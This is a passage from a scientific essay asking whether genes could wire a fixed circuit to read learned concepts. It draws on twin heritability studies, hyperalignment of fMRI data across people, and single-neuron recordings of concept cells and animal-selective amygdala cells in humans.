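However, the alignment itself may lower heritability, because it removes differences in where each brain carries out the same processing, and genes influence some of those differences. In Gruskin's study, hyperalignment within patches of about 10 square centimetres reduced the heritability of activity by 25 to 33 per cent. Genes therefore affect fine layout, and part of the drop that Busch and colleagues found may come from the method rather than the scale.

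Comparing identical twins with repeated scans of one person avoids this difficulty. In *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, connectivity was clearly more similar between two scans of the same person than between scans of identical twins. If the twins differed only because of noise, the two similarities would be about equal. In the visual field maps, though, identical twins were nearly as alike as two scans of the same person, so noise may explain most of the remaining difference between the twins' maps.

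Gruskin and colleagues interpret their results as setting a modest upper limit on genetic control, and they attribute the remaining variation to non-genetic influences such as life experience. This interpretation is too strong for the activity of single points, because nobody knows how much of the remaining variation is noise. Identical twins do differ in ways that their genes didn't determine, but nobody has a good estimate of how large those differences are in fine patterns.

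### What heritability leaves out

A low heritability doesn't show that genes are unimportant. Genes build a hand with five fingers, but most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers is not very heritable. In general,

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

If everyone carries the same genes for a trait, its genetic variance is zero, even if those genes strongly affect the trait. A twin study therefore could not detect a genetic wiring rule that put the face region in the same place in everyone. Eccentricity was the least heritable feature of the visual field maps, yet a similar eccentricity map appears in nearly everyone and is already present in newborn monkeys. Similarly, Gruskin and colleagues found that people's auditory cortex responses to the films were very alike but less heritable than that likeness would predict.

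A high heritability also doesn't show that genes encode a concept. Even if the word region's response is heritable, there is no gene for reading. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that genes may instead influence the representation of central vision that the word region takes over. Pinel and colleagues found signs that the same genes affect the responses of the word region and of a speech area in the left temporal lobe, which would make sense if genes affect the connection between them. *Genetic architecture of the white matter connectome of the human brain* compared common genetic variants in 30,810 people and found that they explained 8 to 30 per cent of the differences in how strongly each region was connected. This method doesn't depend on the assumptions about twins.

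Genes can also make identical twins' brain activity similar by affecting more general traits. When Gruskin and colleagues controlled for the neural timescale, the heritability of activity fell by 20 to 30 per cent in parts of the temporal lobe that process speech. They also note that eye movements are moderately heritable, so identical twins may have similar brain activity partly because they look at the same parts of the screen. Genes that affect how fast someone learns could change the size or strength of every category region without specifying any category. General traits could also explain some of the heritability found in twin studies of people's values.

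For a fixed reader, the size of the differences between people matters more than their heritability. Suppose the position of the face region varies with a standard deviation of 5 mm along one axis, roughly as in Zhen's data, and correlates at 0.25 between identical twins. The typical (root mean square) gap would be 7.1 mm between two strangers and 6.1 mm between identical twins. The same genome would wire the reader in both twins, but that reader would have to find regions almost as far apart as those of strangers.

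Heritable variation in the layout makes the reader less reliable, just as accidents of development do. Natural selection can fit the reader to the population's typical layout, but some families carry genes that move the face region away from it, and a child may inherit such a gene from one parent and the genes for the reader from the other.

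## Different activity patterns, similar relations between concepts

Two people can have quite different activity patterns for a snake and still have the same relations among their patterns for different concepts. For example, the snake pattern may resemble the rope pattern more than the house pattern in both people, even if no single voxel responds the same way in both. The twin studies mostly compared people voxel by voxel or region by region, so they could have missed this similarity. A fixed reader would miss it too, because it connects to individual cells, not to relations between patterns.

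### Comparing distances instead of voxels

The representational geometry of a region is the set of distances between its activity patterns for different things. To measure it, researchers show someone pictures and record the pattern each one produces. For every pair of pictures, they calculate how different the two patterns are, for example as 1 minus their correlation. Twenty pictures give 190 distances, and researchers can then correlate Anna's 190 with Ben's. They don't need to know which of Ben's voxels corresponds to which of Anna's, because each distance compares two patterns from the same brain.

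This method, representational similarity analysis, can even compare species (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). In 2008, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed people and monkeys images of animate and inanimate objects and measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, using fMRI in the people and recordings of single neurons in the monkeys (*Representational maps in the brain*). A human voxel cannot be matched to a monkey neuron, but both kinds of data give a table of distances. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) cites the work as evidence that the response patterns of the two species are related.

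### The same distance, a different response

A made-up example shows why a shared geometry is not enough for a fixed reader. Suppose a region has only two voxels, whose activity can rise above or fall below a resting level. In Anna, a snake produces the pattern (1, 0) and a rope produces (0, 1). Ben's patterns are Anna's turned by 90 degrees, so his snake is (0, 1) and his rope is (−1, 0). In both people, the distance between the two patterns is √2, or about 1.41. A fixed reader with weights (1, 0) passes on only the first voxel's activity. The table adds two more people, whose patterns are turned further.

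| Person (illustration) | Turn | Snake | Rope | Distance | Reader's total for a snake | Reader's total for a rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | −1 |
| Carla | 180° | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.41 | −1 | 0 |
| David | 270° | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the reader detects snakes in Anna, doesn't respond in Ben and Carla, and responds to ropes in David. In Ben, a snake still gives a higher total than a rope, but that doesn't help if genes have already set the threshold. The average total across the four people is zero for both objects, as the derivation for exchangeable cells predicts.

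Ben's code carries as much information as Anna's, and a reader with weights (0, 1) would work perfectly in him. So it matters a great deal how far the codes in real brains are turned relative to each other, and researchers can measure this.

### How hyperalignment works

Hyperalignment estimates the turn from data. Two people watch the same film in a scanner. One person's data form a matrix X, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each voxel, and the other person's data form a reference matrix M of the same size. Row 100 of each matrix is the response to the same moment. The method looks for a matrix R that brings X as close to M as possible:

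minimise ‖XR − M‖², subject to R′R = I

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries, the prime means that rows and columns change places, and I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. The condition on R allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the distances between one person's patterns stay exactly the same. Multiplying out gives

‖XR − M‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖M‖² − 2 tr(R′X′M)

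where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes tr(R′X′M) as large as possible. The matrix X′M has one entry for each pairing of a voxel in one person with a voxel in the other, and the entry is large when the two rise and fall together. Any such matrix splits into

X′M = USV′

This is its singular value decomposition, in which U and V are orthogonal (they only rotate and reflect) and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The quantity to maximise then equals tr(V′R′US). Because V′R′U is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when V′R′U = I. That gives the solution:

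R = UV′

If Anna's patterns are the reference and Ben's are X, the formula gives an R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It turns Ben's snake pattern from (0, 1) into (1, 0) and his rope pattern from (−1, 0) into (0, 1), the same as Anna's.

For a larger group, Haxby and colleagues rotated a second person's data to fit the first person's, averaged the two, rotated a third person's data to fit the average, and continued until they had included everyone. They then rotated each person's data to fit this group average, calculated a new average, and fitted everyone to that to get each person's final R. Researchers can use that R to bring the person's responses in any later experiment into the common space.

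The axes of the common space are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space would fit the data equally well. *Procrustes-based distances for exploring between-matrices similarity* (2023) notes that methods of this family don't give a unique solution. Each axis is a mixture of voxels, with weights that differ from person to person. An axon therefore can't grow towards "dimension 1" of the common space, because no patch of tissue corresponds to it.

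### Reading one brain with a decoder trained on others

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They used 500 voxels from the ventral temporal cortex in each hemisphere, a region on the underside of the brain that contains the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area. Ten participants later looked at still pictures of four kinds of faces (men, women, monkeys and dogs) and three kinds of objects (houses, chairs and shoes). The other 11 looked at six animal species, including ladybirds, mallards and lemurs.

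The researchers then trained a decoder, a program that works out from brain activity what someone is seeing. They trained it on data from all but one person and tested it on the person left out, once with the brains matched only by anatomy and once after hyperalignment. For the still pictures, they also trained a decoder on each person's own brain activity. For the film, the decoder had to identify an 18-second segment among more than 1,000 others, using an alignment based on the other half of the film.

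| What the decoder had to identify | Chance | Trained on other brains, matched by anatomy | Trained on other brains, hyperaligned | Trained on the person's own brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segment | below 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible, as each segment appeared once |
| One of seven kinds of face or object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| One of six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

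After a rotation, a decoder trained on other people's brain activity did as well as one trained on the person's own. This comparison makes the common space look slightly better than it is, because the decoder trained on other people had about ten times as many examples. With more data from each person, the individual decoders might have done better. But the anatomical decoder had the same extra examples and still did much worse.

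The decoder that matched brains by anatomy alone did far better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the accuracy of a decoder trained on the person's own brain, it scored 0.62 for faces and objects but 0.40 for animal species. Faces and houses activate regions in roughly the same places in everyone, as the maps of category regions showed. Finer distinctions, such as between a warbler and a mallard, apparently depend on patterns that vary more between people. Haxby and colleagues matched the brains using an older, volume-based atlas, so better anatomical alignment would probably raise these scores.

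Guntupalli, Hanke and colleagues (2016), in *A Model of Representational Spaces in Human Cortex*, extended the method from one region to the whole cortex. To avoid mixing signals from distant areas, they aligned many small overlapping patches and combined the results. According to *Hyperalignment*, this nearly doubled the correlation between different people's responses to a film, and decoding from small areas became more than ten times as accurate as with anatomical alignment alone. After anatomical alignment, a spot in one brain matched the same spot in another brain hardly any better than it matched a neighboring spot, but after hyperalignment the same spot was clearly the better match, down to the size of a single voxel (about 3 mm).

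The geometry itself also became more similar between people. In one set of film data, the average correlation between people's local geometries rose from 0.21 to 0.32. Rotation alone couldn't cause this increase, because it preserves distances, but the overlapping patches also let information move in from neighbouring cortex. The increase therefore means that some of the same processing happens in slightly different places on the cortex in different people. A correlation of 0.32 is still modest. Noise must account for some of the remaining difference between people, because the comparison uses responses to single moments of a film, but it's unclear how much.

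Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*, tested five alignment methods on four public datasets, with tasks involving pictures, sounds, music and written language. They defined the signal lost to differences between people as the drop in accuracy when a decoder was trained on other people's brains, matched by anatomy, instead of the person's own. The best methods recovered about half of this loss. For example, if a person's own decoder scored 80 per cent and an anatomical one scored 60, the best methods would score about 70. This is less impressive than Haxby's result, but the tasks were more varied and some went beyond vision. The datasets were small, with four to ten people each.

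Optimal transport, one of the most successful alignment methods, pairs voxels in one brain with voxels in another that respond similarly, minimizing the total difference across pairs. It does this without rotating the activity patterns. Its success suggests that a good part of the difference between people comes from similar responses occurring in different places, rather than from responses being thoroughly recombined across voxels.

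DuPre (2022), in *A framework for functional alignment*, reports that blurring the scans, the usual remedy for small differences in position, did not improve decoding between people in the two tasks where the group tried it. This bears directly on fixed readers, because blurring does much the same as a reader that spreads its connections evenly over a wider area.

For some distinctions, aligning people's brains by anatomy barely helps. *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment* (Michalke, 2025) tested whether a decoder trained on other people's brain activity could tell if someone was processing a function word, such as "the", or a content word, such as "dog". The decoder was right 50.8 per cent of the time with anatomical alignment, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and 61 to 64 per cent of the time with functional alignment. Functional alignment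 did much better, though its accuracy was still low.

### Is a decoder a fair stand-in for a fixed reader?

A decoder trained on other brains and matched to a new one only by anatomy can't adjust its weights to that brain. This is its most important similarity to a fixed reader, whose connections natural selection would have to shape in ancestors before they were used in a child.

The decoder's task is in some respects easier than the one genes would face. The decoder can give each of 1,000 voxels its own weight, whereas genes would have to produce the weights with gradients and cell types. In the animal experiment, the decoder also only had to pick the best match among six animals, so chance was one in six. A circuit for freezing has to stay inactive for the thousands of other things a person might be looking at, because an instinct triggered by one in six harmless things would be a serious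 handicap.

In other respects, the comparison underestimates what genes could do. Haxby's decoders were trained on nine or ten brains in the still-picture tests, while evolution has acted on vastly more. The decoder relies on atlas coordinates, but axons follow molecular cues that may track the functional layout more closely. Scanner noise also lowers the decoder's accuracy but doesn't affect axons.

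Voxels are also the wrong unit, because each one averages over something like a million neurons of many types, and a decoder can use only what survives the averaging. A fixed reader that evolved could in principle use other features, such as the activity of only the cells that send axons to the brainstem, or only the cells in one layer, or the timing of their spikes. If one of these features had a more consistent code across people than the average over all cells, the fixed reader could outperform the decoder. There's no particular reason to think that any of them does, but fMRI could not rule it out.

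With these reservations, the decoding results suggest that a fixed reader could handle broad distinctions fairly well but would do worse with finer ones. Broad distinctions may include more than faces and places. Huth (2012) used films to map responses to 1,705 categories of objects and actions, and found that preferences changed smoothly across the cortex in a layout that different people shared. A reader could use such a layout to detect something like "animal".

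However, the smooth layout leaves out a lot of detail. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) scanned 18 people during a nature documentary and labelled each shot with words such as "giraffe", "eating" and "grass". They trained a model on 17 people to predict the activity at each point on the cortex from the meanings of the words, then tested it on the eighteenth. When they matched brains by anatomy, the model's map of meanings was blurrier than one built from the person's own data. Hyperalignment restored the detail, and the model then predicted activity better than one trained on the person's own data. They used a good surface-based anatomical alignment, so this result doesn't have the weakness of Haxby's older atlas.

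### What stays different after alignment

Rotation can make two people's patterns match completely only if their geometries are identical, and they are not. Charest and colleagues (2014) are the usual reference for person-specific geometry, and *Hyperalignment* cites them for revealing such individual differences. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* examined two areas deep in the temporal lobe that help people distinguish very similar objects. It compared how similar participants said objects of the same kind looked with the distances between their activity patterns for those objects. A person's patterns predicted that person's own judgements better than they predicted someone else's.

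Suppose Anna keeps snakes and Ben once stepped on one while hiking. Anna's pattern for "snake" might lie closer to "pet", and Ben's closer to "danger". No rotation could then align Anna's patterns for all three concepts with Ben's at once. Even a reader that worked in both people might respond to different neighbours of the target concept in each.

The differences that remain after hyperalignment are smaller but, as the study of 1,115 children found, more repeatable. *Hyperalignment* reports the same for 82 per cent of the patches of cortex tested. It also reports that differences in fine patterns predict general intelligence better than differences in coarse patterns do.

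The variation that shared dimensions leave unexplained is another reason not to overstate how much people share. Haxby and colleagues could decode as well with 35 dimensions of the common space as with all 1,000, but those 35 accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in responses to new parts of the film. The other 42 per cent includes both scanner noise and responses particular to each viewer, which the analysis doesn't separate.

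### Shared dimensions and newer decoders

Very little of the shared structure corresponds to the category regions that a fixed reader could find most easily. The contrast between faces and objects explained only 7 per cent of the variation in the ventral temporal cortex's responses to the film, against 22 per cent for the strongest single dimension. The common space does contain the face region, and hyperalignment can use other people's scans to predict quite accurately where a person's face-selective cortex lies.

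*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024) compared two ways to predict the visual cortex's responses to pictures of objects. Placing the objects along 30 continuous dimensions derived from people's behaviour predicted the responses better than sorting them into 52 categories, such as food and clothing. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* (2026) found that the relations between activity patterns in the ventral temporal cortex during natural scenes reflected the meaning of actions surprisingly well, including how social an action was.

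A dimension for "social" would be a more attractive target for an innate circuit than a region for chairs. But a dimension that many people share in a common space may be encoded in different voxels in each person. To read it, the circuit would need suitable weights across the whole region, and a small rotation of the dimension would make those weights wrong.

Decoders that work across people have improved. In *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023), one decoder trained on aligned brain activity from several people did as well as separate decoders for each person. Alignment helped most when researchers had little data from the new person. In *Through their eyes* (2024), researchers trained a program on one person to reconstruct the pictures that person was looking at, then used it on three others. They aligned the four people's brain activity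 using up to 952 pictures that everyone had seen, about a tenth of each person's data. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (2026) reports a faster method that also improves decoding in people whose data were not used in training.

*Hyperalignment* describes an application in which researchers used other people's responses to a stimulus to predict the pattern it would produce in someone who had never been exposed to it. They then used the prediction as a target in neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their own brain activity. This suggests that one person's pattern for a concept can be useful for another person once a rotation translates it.

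### What alignment costs

In Haxby's study, it took most of the film, about 85 minutes, to find the rotation that gave the highest accuracy. The film's specific content hardly mattered, since the decoder identified animals just as well when the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the half minute after it. But the stimuli had to be varied. Alignments based on the still pictures worked for those pictures but transferred badly to the film, where accuracy fell from 65.8 to 17.6 per cent in one group and from 74.9 to 28.3 per cent in the other. A few innate reference stimuli would therefore probably not align a whole region, though they might align the small part of the space that they cover.

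The genome has enough room to store such a rotation, as it does for the address of a single neuron. A rotation of 500 voxels has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 independent values, so both hemispheres together need about 250,000 for each person. At an illustrative 8 bits per value, they would fill about a million base pairs, or 0.03 per cent of the human genome. Whole-cortex methods need more values. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* calculated 59,412 local rotations for every participant. But the correct rotation differs from person to person and doesn't exist until that person's cortex has learned its patterns, so a genome passed on at conception can't contain it.

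Some methods align brains without showing everyone the same stimuli. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* proposes one, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose another in *Data-driven ANN-based visual decoding enables unsupervised functional alignment*. These methods still require recordings of the brains they align.

Connectivity hyperalignment is more relevant to what genes could do. It matches brains by how strongly activity at each point rises and falls with activity in other parts of the brain, rather than by responses to a film, and researchers can measure this while people rest. In one comparison, the average accuracy for identifying film segments was 1.0 per cent with anatomical alignment, 10.4 per cent with connectivity and 13.7 per cent with responses to the film. The connections of a piece of cortex therefore largely predict how it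 will respond. Guntupalli and Haxby (2017) add in *Common model of the human connectome* that the connectivity people share lies more in fine local variation than in the coarse division into areas.

Genes influence connections, but this method does not show that they could wire a fixed reader to a learned concept. The method used the activity of adult brains, after decades of learning had shaped their connections. It also compares each point's links to many distant targets with a reference from other people. A growing axon can't make that comparison, because it encounters only the molecules along its path. To guide it to the right place, those molecules would have to reflect the fine pattern of connections before learning had formed it.

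The genome could also, in theory, store some of the geometry. A list of distances between 100 concepts would have just 4,950 entries. A circuit could then find the pattern whose distances to all the others best matched those listed for "snake". Two concepts would not be enough, because the distance from snake to rope is the same as the distance from rope to snake, but a larger and less symmetrical set might single out each one. No known circuit does anything like this. It could work only after the cortex had learned most of the concepts, and it would have to compare their patterns and change its own connections to match, so it would no longer be a fixed reader.

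## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Electrodes can show what a single neuron responds to, which brain scans can't. In people, they often record from the medial temporal lobe (MTL), on the inner side of the temporal lobe. The MTL contains the hippocampus, the amygdala (important in emotion) and the cortex around them, and it is central to memory. Some of its neurons are concept cells, each of which responds to one person, place or thing across different pictures and to its written and spoken name. If genes could reserve a concept cell for snakes, an innate circuit would need only a single connection to detect snakes.

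### Recording from single neurons in people

When drugs fail to control someone's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for about a week to find out where the seizures start and whether they can remove that tissue. *Plugging in to Human Memory* (Quian Quiroga, 2019) describes how researchers also use these electrodes to record spikes from neurons. A bundle of fine wires runs through each hollow electrode and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip. Each wire picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and software sorts the spikes by shape. A single unit is a group of spikes that seems to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit is a group that the software can't separate any further.

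Researchers can't move the wires to look for a better cell, so they try many pictures instead. In a screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures of people, animals, places and objects, some of which the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. The researchers quickly work out which pictures made a unit respond, and later show the patient several new pictures of the same things.

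Epilepsy might distort the results, but Quian Quiroga considers this very unlikely. Responses are similar in the hemisphere where the seizures don't start, and epilepsy should make neurons respond to more things, but these neurons respond to very few.

### From pictures to names

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units (343 single units and 650 multi-units) in eight patients. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responsive units responded to an average of only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and for almost none of the other 80 pictures. In *Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing*, Mormann, Kornblith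 and colleagues (2008) found a similar proportion of responsive neurons in a larger sample, 398 of 3,278 in 35 patients.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit responded to a particular thing rather than to a particular photograph by measuring how well its firing separated all the pictures of that thing from the rest. They compared the result with the results for 99 random groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 separated the real group better than any random one. Most of these responded to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal, such as a spider, and two to a food.

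Only eight of the 132 units responded both to an individual and to that individual's written name. One of them fired for the actress Halle Berry, including when she was dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in the same costume. Another unit fired for pictures of the Sydney Opera House, for its written name and for the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit's response matched what the patient thought the building was.

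The same team then added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two examples from that study. A hippocampal neuron fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fired for Saddam Hussein's picture and his written and spoken name, and for nobody else among the pictures and names presented. A camper's brain needs some response of this kind if hearing the word "snake" is to have the same effect as seeing the animal.

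### How many cells respond to each thing?

It is tempting to conclude that each concept has its own cell. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked out why the recordings do not support this. They defined a cell's sparseness, a, as the share of all the things a person knows that make the cell respond. If the cell is shown S unrelated pictures, the probability that it responds to exactly s of them is

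P(s | a) = C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. Waydo and colleagues began by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to find which values best fit the responses. For a single cell, the average estimate comes out at (s + 1)/(S + 2), so a cell that ignores 100 pictures gives an estimate of about 1 per cent. If dozens of cells ignore the same 100 pictures, the true figure is probably much lower, so the researchers analysed all the cells in a session together.

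They applied the method to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. When they counted only strong responses, the average estimate was 0.54 per cent, and they concluded that the true value probably lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent. The MTL has about a billion neurons, so at 0.54 per cent a typical picture activates around 5 million of them. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of those kinds.

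As an illustration, suppose that 0.5 per cent of cells respond to any one item. The probability that a given cell responds to at least one of 100 independent pictures is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

Recording a few dozen cells in a session should therefore reveal several that respond to something the patient is shown. A cell that fires only for Jennifer Aniston during the session would probably also fire for dozens of things the patient wasn't shown.

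Suppose instead that each concept had exactly one cell among the billion. A session that recorded 47 units and showed 100 pictures would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of recording even one cell that responded to a picture. If each concept had many cells, but each cell still responded to only one of 10,000 concepts, 100 pictures would activate about 1 per cent of cells. In the 2005 experiment, about 13 per cent responded.

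The milder version is harder to exclude. Waydo and colleagues point out that the cells might signal which things are recent or familiar, covering only a few hundred at a time. Each cell could then respond to only one or a few of them, though each picture would still activate millions of cells. Eight of the 51 units in the 2005 experiment responded to two different things, but six of those were multi-units, which may have combined signals from neurons that respond to different things.

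The model also fits less well than Waydo and colleagues suggest. At 0.54 per cent, it predicts about 16 responsive units in an average session, but there were about 8. The number of pictures that triggered a response was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), so there were fewer responsive cells than predicted, and each responded to more pictures on average. Some cells may be much less selective than others, or the pictures may not have been independent.

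Two biases in the estimate make the code look less sparse than it is. Researchers show patients people and places they know, which tend to activate more cells than unfamiliar ones. Electrodes also miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. Researchers typically identify only one to five of the 120 to 140 neurons within range of a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus. On the other hand, some of the silent cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive ones raises the estimate to 0.9 per cent. Earlier experiments missed many selective cells because, according to the supplement to the 2005 paper *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, researchers set the threshold for detecting spikes at the start of a recording, when those cells were silent.

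### Relatives, researchers and new pairings

Some of the cells respond to people whom the patient's genes could not have encoded. Medical Xpress' *Oprah, Luke Skywalker and Maradona* (2009) describes responses to a researcher whom the patient had not known a day or two earlier. A cell that did so might already have responded to something else, such as hospital staff, but it must have acquired its response to that researcher within days.

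Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded such changes as they happened. They first found units that responded to a person but not to a certain landmark, or the reverse. They then showed the patient a composite picture of that person at that landmark and tested whether the patient remembered the pairing. One hippocampal neuron fired strongly for a member of the patient's family but not for the Eiffel Tower. After the patient saw the two together once, the neuron's firing for the tower alone rose from 3.6 to 7.6 spikes per second. Its average response to the other landmarks fell slightly.

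The team recorded 613 units in 14 patients. Of the 51 that responded to a picture at the start, 21 began to respond to the picture newly paired with it within a few trials. Among the 562 that had not responded to anything, no more changed than expected by chance. The new associations therefore seem to have formed in cells that already represented one of the two things. Alternatively, the Eiffel Tower may have made the patient think of the relative, in which case the cell still represented only the relative. In both cases, the landmark came to affect the cell through learning.

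A single neuron can also respond to several things that a person came to associate long before the experiment. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, asked 12 patients to rate how closely they connected the things in the pictures. When a neuron responded to more than one of these things, the patient usually considered them related. One neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those relatives. The team found the same tendency in 261 units from 49 patients when they measured association by the number of web pages that mentioned both things.

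Recall probably doesn't explain these shared responses, because they began after an average of 253 milliseconds, compared with 409 in an earlier experiment in which a cue made people recall a picture. According to *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, most neurons that responded to several things responded to each in the same way. The activity of one such neuron would therefore not be enough to tell which of those things the person was thinking about.

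However, the overlap is small. A neuron that responded to one thing had about a 4 per cent chance of also responding to something closely associated with it, compared with 1 per cent for something weakly associated. Even if genes could connect an innate circuit to the cells for "danger", the circuit would reach only a small share of the cells for "snake", and only in someone who had learned to associate the two.

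### What neighbouring cells respond to

If cells for related things lay next to each other, genes might direct a connection to the right area. De Falco and colleagues looked for this arrangement at 72 electrodes that had each picked up more than one responsive unit. They found that the things neighbouring units responded to were no more closely related than other pairs. Quian Quiroga reports that at one electrode in the amygdala, one unit responded mainly to Sandra Bullock, another only to Jennifer Lopez, and a third to Kris Kristofferson, Kenny Rogers and Mel Gibson.

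This result doesn't rule out a weak tendency for neighbouring neurons to respond to related concepts, and it may not apply outside the MTL. De Falco and colleagues note that neighbouring neurons in some areas of monkey cortex respond to related things. In the hippocampus, though, a connection to one small patch would reach cells for unrelated concepts, much as the derivation for exchangeable cells assumes.

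Nobody has directly compared where the cells for one concept lie in different people. Surgeons place electrodes differently in each patient, and scans can't show exactly where each wire ends. The evidence against a shared map is therefore indirect, and consists of how quickly cells acquire new responses and the lack of order among neighbouring cells.

Chance differences in activity may help determine which cells store a memory. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) looked for signs that a few neurons responded very strongly to a few remembered items. As *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022) explains, such responses give the distribution of spike counts a long upper tail without changing its average much. In the 2025 recordings, this tail appeared only in the hippocampus, and only for items that the person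 later remembered and that had raised a neuron's firing from low to high when first presented. If excitability at that moment determines which cells store an item, genes have little control over which cells those are. But the early rise in firing could have been the neuron's first response to the item rather than the reason the neuron came to store it.

### Sparse or distributed?

Researchers still disagree about what kind of code these recordings reveal. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) instead found that information about categories was spread over many neurons, each contributing only at certain moments. It used computer models to work out which of five categories a picture belonged to from the spikes of 721 hippocampal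 neurons in 24 people.

These findings can be reconciled. Telling five broad categories apart is a different task from identifying one person, and a model can combine small changes in firing that Waydo's criterion would not count as responses. The same neurons could therefore carry strong, sparse signals about individuals and weak, distributed signals about categories. Both would be hard for a fixed reader to use, because it would need connections to the right few cells for the sparse signals and suitable weights on a great many cells for the distributed ones.

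The recordings come from the MTL, which also limits what they can show. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the MTL on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally. Concept cells may mainly help form and retrieve memories about a snake, while the neocortex recognises it using a different code.

### Animals in the right amygdala

Cells in the right amygdala respond disproportionately to animals, which does not fit the picture of cells that could come to represent anything. *A category-specific response to animals in the right human amygdala* (2011), by Florian Mormann and colleagues, reports recordings from 41 patients who looked at pictures of people, animals, landmarks and objects. Only about 10 per cent of the pictures showed animals, yet 25 of the 70 responsive units in the right amygdala responded to them, compared with 7 of 61 in the left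 amygdala. The hippocampus showed no preference for any category.

A hard-wired circuit could use this preference because it occurs in a predictable place. The published counts imply that, across both sides of the amygdala, an animal picture triggered roughly four times as many responses as a non-animal picture. A circuit that added up activity across the right amygdala might therefore detect an animal without depending on any particular cell.

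Mormann's team suggests that evolution adapted the amygdala to process animals because they could be predators or prey. The cells did not seem to be responding to fear, since the pictures that triggered them included cute animals as well as frightening ones, and ratings of how pleasant or arousing the pictures were did not predict the response. However, the ratings covered only 23 pictures and came from people other than the patients. *Unconscious Processing of Negative Animals and Objects*, a brain-scanning study, found instead that the left amygdala responded more to animals than to objects only when the pictures were negative.

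The right amygdala's preference for animals could come from an innate concept of "animal" or from the inputs it receives. Responses to animals began after an average of 324 milliseconds, which Mormann's team thinks is more consistent with a signal from the cortex's object-recognition pathway than with a fast route that bypasses it. If the right amygdala receives more input from parts of the cortex that represent living things, its cells will come to respond to animals more often, even if no gene specifies what an animal is. Similarly, many neurons in the parahippocampal cortex respond preferentially to scenes, and this too could come from the inputs the region receives.

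Recordings from monkeys are consistent with an innate contribution. *Fast Detection of Snakes and Emotional Faces in the Macaque Amygdala* describes a neuron that responded more to snakes than to any other category tested, including other predators. In *Fast responses to images of animate and inanimate objects*, Cleeren, Popivanov and colleagues (2020) found very fast responses in the amygdala that differed between categories. But selectivity alone can't show whether a cell's preference is innate or learned.

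The human experiment used only pictures, so it is unclear whether the same cells would respond to the word "snake". A general response to animals would also not be enough for a fear of snakes. A typical animal-responsive unit responded to about a third of the animal pictures, and one neuron responded only to the three rodents. A circuit with fixed connections could pick out snakes only if it were connected in advance to the cells that would come to respond to them.

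## Smell: one pathway for learned odours and another for innate responses

A mouse that has never met a fox avoids fox odour, and it can learn to approach or avoid almost any other smell. Smell is therefore a good place to look for a fixed reader. Researchers have traced the innate and learned pathways from the same receptors, and in mice they can switch parts of each pathway on and off.

### From the nose to two destinations

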